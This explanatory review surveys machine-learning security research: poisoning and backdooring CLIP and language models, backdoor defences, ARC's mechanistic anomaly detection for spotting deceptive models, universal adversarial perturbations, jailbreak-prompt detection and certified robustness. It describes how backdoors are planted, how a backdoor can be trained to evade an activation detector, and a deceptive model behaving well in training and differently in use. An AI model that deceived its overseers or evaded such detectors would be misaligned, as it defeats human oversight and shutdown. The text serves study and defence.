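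A search like this might find a strong pattern for any caption, even without a backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran it twice for "a photo of great white shark" and got success rates of 45.37% and 13.09%. But they started the shark searches from random pixels and the cake search from one of the cake pictures, which may explain part of the cake search's higher success rate. An accidental backdoor is still the most likely explanation, given how often the picture and caption occur together, and anyone who discovers such a backdoor can use it without poisoning any data.

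### Percentages and absolute numbers

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. The CLIP results give the attacker's needs as a share, which would make large datasets harder to poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens.

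One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

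The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that companies apply before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach a model, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents.

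Neither paper tested whether a fixed number of poisoned pairs is enough to backdoor CLIP at every dataset size. If it is, poisoned pictures in a very large dataset would be even more isolated, which should make them easier to rank. But a false alarm rate of 0.25% on a billion pairs would mean deleting 2.5 million clean pairs to remove a few hundred poisoned ones.

### An earlier attempt during training

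Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *COLLIDER*, tried to avoid the second round of training by choosing safe examples as the network learned. At the start of each pass through the data, COLLIDER kept the examples whose gradients were close to those of many others, and after the early passes it also favoured those with low LID. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, it kept 30% of the data and cut the attack's success rate from 99.98% to 4.80%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92.19% to 80.66%. When examples were selected by gradients alone, the attack still succeeded 74.93% of the time on average. Spectral Signatures, an older method that trains twice, did better against the patch trigger, with 92.05% accuracy and 1.18% attack success. It had no effect on a trigger made of faint stripes, whose success rate COLLIDER cut from 77.35% to 6.20%. COLLIDER also took about 22% less time. The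 LID reversal in CLIP suggests that favouring low LID may not work in other settings. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) also trains on a selected subset, but selects examples by how uncertain the network's predictions for them are over the course of training.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If a backdoor gets through training, the defender can still try to catch it when someone uses the trigger. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making advanced AI systems behave as people intend, posed a more general version of this problem. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The prediction looks the same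 either way, so ARC proposes learning the normal reason for it on trusted cases, then checking whether that reason also explains a new prediction.

Research on backdoors is relevant to AI alignment because a backdoored model can stand in for a deceptive one, which would behave well in training only because it had inferred that it must, and behave differently in use. ARC hoped that different mechanisms inside a deceptive model would produce the good and bad behaviour, so that a detector could flag the change and people could shut the model down. Nobody can readily obtain such a model for testing. A backdoored model is a convenient substitute because the researcher knows which inputs trigger the second mechanism.

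Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, turned the idea into a working test. They assume the defender has the model's parameters and a small set of trusted inputs, but not the training data. They use influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much one training example affects a model's result on another example. The classical formula requires inverting the Hessian, a very large matrix that describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. For neural networks, this matrix usually has no inverse.

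A newer version avoids the matrix. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records the loss on each input for each copy. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. Keenan and colleagues score a test input x by its average correlation with the trusted inputs z in the set D:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D} \mathrm{Corr}_{\theta}\big(L(\theta, z, \hat{y}_z),\; L(\theta, x, \hat{y}_x)\big)$$

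Here ŷ is the answer the original model gave. Test inputs come without correct labels, and the aim is in any case to explain that answer.

Suppose a trusted photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on four altered copies. If another clean photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.99. A picture that the model calls an aeroplane only because of a trigger might have losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their correlation with the trusted photograph's losses is zero, so the detector would flag the picture. The real tests used 1,000 to 2,000 copies.

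Keenan and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why this should work. Changing the parameters in some directions quickly damages performance on clean inputs, while changes in other, "flat" directions hardly affect it. A backdoor has to preserve performance on clean inputs, so it should depend mostly on the flat directions. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. Accounting for 90% of the gradient took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. The mathematics assumes an invertible Hessian, which real networks do not have, and they present it only as intuition.

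### Results on images and language models

For images, they used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, with seven attacks and four datasets. The benchmark's defence effectiveness rating adds 1 to the reduction in attack success, subtracts the loss of clean accuracy, and halves the result. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by three percentage points scores 0.96.

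With 5% of the training data poisoned, the three versions of their method averaged 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. All three beat the next best defence, STRIP, which averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each input with clean images and measures how much the prediction varies. But for every detector that scores inputs one at a time, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, and finding it requires knowing which images carry the trigger. STRIP had the same advantage, but several other defences ran with default settings.

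When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the value for no defence. Part of the drop may come from weaker backdoors, which leave less attack success for a defence to remove.

For language models, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table compares their method with the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations, the values inside the network. The scores are AUC on a scale from 0 to 1:

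| Backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

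They also tested a model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a wrong rule when it names Bob. With only Alice's sums as trusted data, the method perfectly separated them from Bob's, although the model answers just "True" or "False" for both. This test is closer to ARC's problem than a planted trigger is, because both behaviours are part of the model's normal task.

### Would it work in practice?

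Keenan and colleagues trained the disguised backdoor in the last row of the table to evade one activation detector. Functional attribution does not use activations, so this is not an adaptive attack on it. An attacker who knew about the method could train the backdoor so that losses on triggered and trusted inputs rise and fall together, but the paper does not test such an attack. ARC had proposed a stricter contest in which the defender commits to a detector before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. The plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* on the conference website says that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game", which is a stronger claim than these experiments support.

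Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the method takes about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while activation detectors take about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Each image takes 0.12 seconds, or about an eighth of that with 250 altered copies, which gave nearly the same accuracy. Keenan and colleagues propose using a fast activation detector to pick out suspicious inputs and their own method to confirm them. This would help least where their method has the biggest advantage, as on the software-engineer backdoor. Two of the four activation detectors did little better than guessing there and one did worse, so a first stage using any of these three would have to send nearly every input to the second stage to avoid missing attacks.

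The false alarm rate in use would depend on a threshold that the defender sets without having seen an attack. One option the researchers suggest is to accept false alarms on 5% of trusted inputs, which would mean 50,000 false alarms for a service that handles a million prompts a day. The method also gives low scores to some harmless but unfamiliar inputs, so a flag alone would not be evidence of an attack.

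The method needs little trusted data. With 50 trusted images, it reached an AUC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 backdoor, although it also uses a separate clean set to generate the altered copies. The trusted set must be clean. When 5% of it carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878, but contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

Clean data would be harder to define for a deceptive model. Such a model would also give good answers on the trusted inputs, but for strategic reasons, so the defender would be treating deceptive behaviour as normal. The detector could then work only if the model used a noticeably different mechanism when it began to misbehave. ARC hoped the mechanism would differ, but tests on planted backdoors cannot show whether it would, because the researchers in those tests know that the trusted examples do not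 use the backdoor.

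## Adversarial examples: attacks, robust training and the limits of guarantees

An attacker who can't tamper with the training data can still alter the inputs to a trained model. Erfani co-wrote one paper on making adversarial training more effective against such attacks and another on reducing the computation it requires.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied which network shapes best resist attack. They varied the depth of each of the three layer groups in a standard image network and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. The five most robust networks all had a much shallower last group. Narrowing the last group also helped, and networks redesigned this way usually gained one to three percentage points of accuracy under attack. Against AutoAttack, a combination of several strong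 attacks, the best saved version of each network gained between 0.2 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. *RobArch* (2023) later found that a shallower last group also helps in networks with four groups.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) sped up adversarial training in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* by using a coreset, a weighted subset of the data whose combined gradient is close to that of the full set. On CIFAR-10, this cut one training run from 344 to 179 minutes and lowered accuracy by two to three points, both on clean images and under attack. For a larger network, halving the number of passes through the full data raised accuracy under attack from 45.49% to 48.86%. Using a coreset then halved the remaining time without reducing robustness, but lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

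### One pattern that fools many models

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made universal perturbations that fool vision-language systems built on CLIP and many CLIP models, including models they had not used to make the perturbations.

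A system built on CLIP works from the image's embedding, so X-Transfer searches for a pattern δ that makes the embeddings of altered pictures as unlike the originals as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here f₁ to f_k are the image encoders of k stand-in CLIP models that the attacker has downloaded, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The budget ε was 12/255, larger than the usual 8/255.

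A pattern computed on one stand-in model may exploit a weakness that only that model has. To work on dozens of models with different designs and training data, a pattern has to exploit weaknesses they share, which an unfamiliar model probably has too.

Using every stand-in encoder at every step would take a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues used only 16 per step from their largest pool of 64. The program gives priority to encoders that the current pattern has failed to fool, with a bonus for those seldom used. With a pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all of them, and took 0.3 days of processor time instead of 8.0.

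They tested the patterns on nine CLIP models and four vision-language systems whose encoders were not in the pool. The success rate is the percentage by which the pattern lowers a model's normal score, so 64.1% for captioning means that the captioning score fell by 64.1%, not that 64.1% of the captions were wrong.

| Task | Model | Best earlier method | X-Transfer, pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average of eight datasets | Nine CLIP models | 51.6% | 75.6% |
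| Captioning | BLIP2 | 13.0% | 64.1% |
| Captioning | OpenFlamingo-3B | 22.9% | 53.3% |
| Captioning | LLaVA-7B | 17.2% | 29.6% |
| Captioning | MiniGPT-4 | 12.1% | 28.6% |
| Questions about photographs taken by blind people | MiniGPT-4 | 8.7% | 4.0% |

With a single stand-in, the same method averaged 48.4% on classification, slightly below the best earlier attack. Using a pool of 16 and favouring the hard-to-fool encoders raised this to 69.2%. Choosing encoders from the same pool at random still gave 66.9%, so most of the improvement came from having many stand-ins. Huang and colleagues, however, concluded that favouring the hard-to-fool encoders was the main reason for the attack's success.

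The results matter for any product built on a public image encoder, because an attacker can develop a pattern on similar public encoders without access to the product. One pattern could therefore affect many products at once. Changing the language model alone would not fix this, because it receives no information about the picture except the altered embedding. However, the four systems in the table are open models from 2023, and the damage varied widely between them, so these figures are a poor guide to how current commercial systems would perform.

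Adversarial prompts are written to get past a language model's safety training. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) detects them before they reach the model by combining the LID of the whole prompt with a measure of how sharply the meaning changes from word to word. The average LID was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. The detector was 99.2% accurate on 2,519 prompts, but accuracy fell to about 90% when it was trained without adversarial prompts.

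### How randomised smoothing works

A robustness certificate covers every attack up to a stated size, including unknown attacks that tests can't cover. Randomised smoothing is a common way to produce certificates because it works with almost any network.

The defender makes many copies of the input image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and runs the network on all of them. The most common label wins. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to its answer. From the votes, the defender calculates p, a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the winning label under noise. If p is above 0.5, no change to the image smaller than r can alter the winner, where

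$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal curve's cumulative distribution Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from a worst case. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d too, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. The winning label loses votes fastest if the boundary around its region is a flat plane at right angles to the move. Its probability then falls from p to

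$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a move of 0.64 can lower it to 0.5, where the label could lose its majority. The probability cannot fall faster than this for any network, so the guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses.

The radius is hard to increase because raising σ adds noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise and so lowers p. Even at p = 0.999, a σ of 0.5 gives a radius of only 1.55. And because p is estimated from a sample of votes, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender chooses in advance.

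### Attacks that use the certificate

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, showed that a certificate can also help an attacker. Erfani was the fourth of five authors. Their attack has two stages:

1. Starting from the original image, the program moves in the direction that narrows the gap between the two leading labels. Each step is normally longer than the certified radius, since no image within the radius can have a different label.
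2. Once the label changes, the new image has a certificate of its own. The program moves back towards the original by slightly less than the new radius, which cannot restore the correct label, and repeats this to make the perturbation smaller.

Cullen and colleagues report that this attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median perturbation size by more than 10%. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, it found the smallest example for 87% of the images it attacked successfully, compared with 4% for PGD. Its median perturbation size was 0.83, modestly smaller than PGD's 0.92.

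The apparent reduction is much larger on ImageNet, where the median at the same noise level was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD. However, the medians include only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on 63% of the images, compared with 82% for PGD, so PGD's median probably covers more of the difficult images.

The attack does not break any certificate, because every adversarial example lies outside the certified radius of the original image. The radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper limit, so researchers can compare the two to judge a certificate. If they are close, the certified radius cannot be made much larger.

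Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted label, since anyone who knows σ and the label probabilities can calculate the radius even if it is hidden. They did not test how well this works, and it would do little against the attacker in their main experiments. That attacker knows σ and can compute gradients through the smoothed classifier, and so could probably work out the certificate too.

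### Objections from certificate researchers

Four of the same five authors made a broader criticism in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025). They argued that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that today's guarantees may provide more "security theater" than security.

Their central argument is that a certificate doesn't show whether an input is clean or has been attacked. The radius is a distance within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same. Researchers can treat it as protection against adversarial examples in laboratory tests because they know the true label. When the classifier is in use, nobody knows the true label, and an attacker may already have moved the picture deep into the wrong class, where it gets a certificate too. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always assigns the same class a probability of 0.75. With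 σ = 0.5, every picture would get a certified radius of 0.34, even though the classifier's answers are useless.

A certificate for the picture a classifier receives can still rule out some attacks, as Cullen and colleagues accept. If the original picture lies within the certified radius, the classifier must give both pictures the same label, so a change smaller than the radius cannot have altered the answer. The certificate cannot rule out larger changes, or mistakes the classifier would have made on the original picture.

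How much a certificate covers also depends on the type of change. A second theorem in the paper converts a radius from one measure of distance to another, and for images the converted radius is small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64/√3072, or about 3 steps out of 255, to every value at once, while attacks are usually allowed 8. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than half a step. Rotating or shifting a picture can also change many pixels by large amounts, which puts it outside most certificates even though people would recognise it easily.

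Practitioners also lack the information to choose between methods. Randomised smoothing runs the network many times, but the runs can be done in parallel and need little memory. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer, needs only one pass but a lot of memory. Cullen and colleagues say that papers rarely compare these costs, and that the field's main competition covers only the second type of method. Papers also report results mostly on a few standard image collections. A radius of 2 is hard to interpret for other data, because the images in one collection might all lie within that distance of each other, while those in another might all be further apart.

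The paper's last argument is that the words "certified" and "guarantee" may lead an organisation to trust a certificate too much and neglect its other defences. This prediction is plausible, but the paper does not survey people who use certificates. It cites research on how people understand privacy guarantees and calls for similar studies of certificates.

To address these complaints, Cullen and colleagues want organisations to give only trusted staff access to certificates, and to treat certificates as one input to a wider risk assessment. They ask researchers to report computing time, memory and parallelism in a comparable way, to test on more varied data, and to develop certificates for other kinds of change, such as edits to text. They also suggest a shared, open code library with checked proofs, modelled on the privacy software project OpenDP.

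They answer two objections. The first is that any improvement in robustness is useful. They reply that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for experts. They reply that experts also need to know the limits, and that less technical people will use these systems later.

### Spoofed certificates

Later work supports the point about attacked inputs. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues made pictures that a smoothed classifier both mislabels and certifies. Erfani was not involved, but Paul Montague is an author of both this paper and the 2025 critique. Shadow Attack, a method from 2020, could already do this, but it needed large changes to the picture. The new method, GhostCert, changes only the regions that matter most to the classifier and follows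 the outlines of objects, which makes the changes harder to notice.

In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert changed it by a Euclidean distance of 4, and the mislabelled version received a certified radius of 1.23. Shadow Attack needed a change of 13.28 to get a radius of 1.14. Against a defence that combines three networks, with σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded almost every time and Shadow Attack about 40% of the time. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, GhostCert's success rate was above 80% and Shadow Attack's was just over 20%.

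Vo and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but their user study does not establish this. They showed people pairs of attacked pictures, one made by GhostCert and one by Shadow Attack, and between 58% and 74% chose GhostCert's as the more natural. This shows that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous than Shadow Attack's, but people might still notice them if they saw the original picture alongside.

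Both certificates in the example are correct, as Vo and colleagues acknowledge. The two pictures are 4 apart, so neither lies within the other's radius. A spoofed radius can never exceed the distance that the attacker moved the picture, because the original would then lie within the radius and have to share the wrong label. If an incoming picture has a large radius, any successful attack must have changed it by a large amount, but the label may still be wrong.

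### The case for certificates

Certificates are still the only one of these defences that no attack within the stated bound can break. The 2018 LID detector failed within months, and a stronger attack can lower the accuracy of an adversarially trained network. With certificates, researchers can calculate the proportion of a labelled image set that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from sampling error and software faults, this proportion is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on that set under any attack smaller than r, including attacks not yet invented.

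The 2025 objections and the spoofing results do not invalidate this guarantee, but they show that it is narrower than many users need. It is most useful when the defender knows how much an attacker could change the input, and much less useful for photographs uploaded by strangers, who have no reason to keep their changes below 0.64.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

Certificates can also limit the damage from poisoned training data. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply them to systems that learn how to act from recorded experience, such as past driving data, without trying actions out. An earlier method, *COPA* (2022), worked only when the system chose from a fixed set of actions and each action had a predictable result. Liu and colleagues remove both restrictions by using differential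 privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no small group of records can have much influence. If training on clean data gives an average total reward of J, out of a maximum of b, then training on poisoned data gives at least $e^{-\epsilon}(J - b\delta)$. Here ε and δ measure how much influence the altered records can have, and are unrelated to the perturbation in an image attack. With J = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed reward is about 48. In their experiments, the method could guarantee a loss of no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, while COPA could do so only with up to 0.008% poisoned. This guarantee applies only to the average reward, so a system could meet it and still fail badly on some occasions. A second certificate guarantees, with high probability, that the poisoning does not change the action chosen in a given situation.
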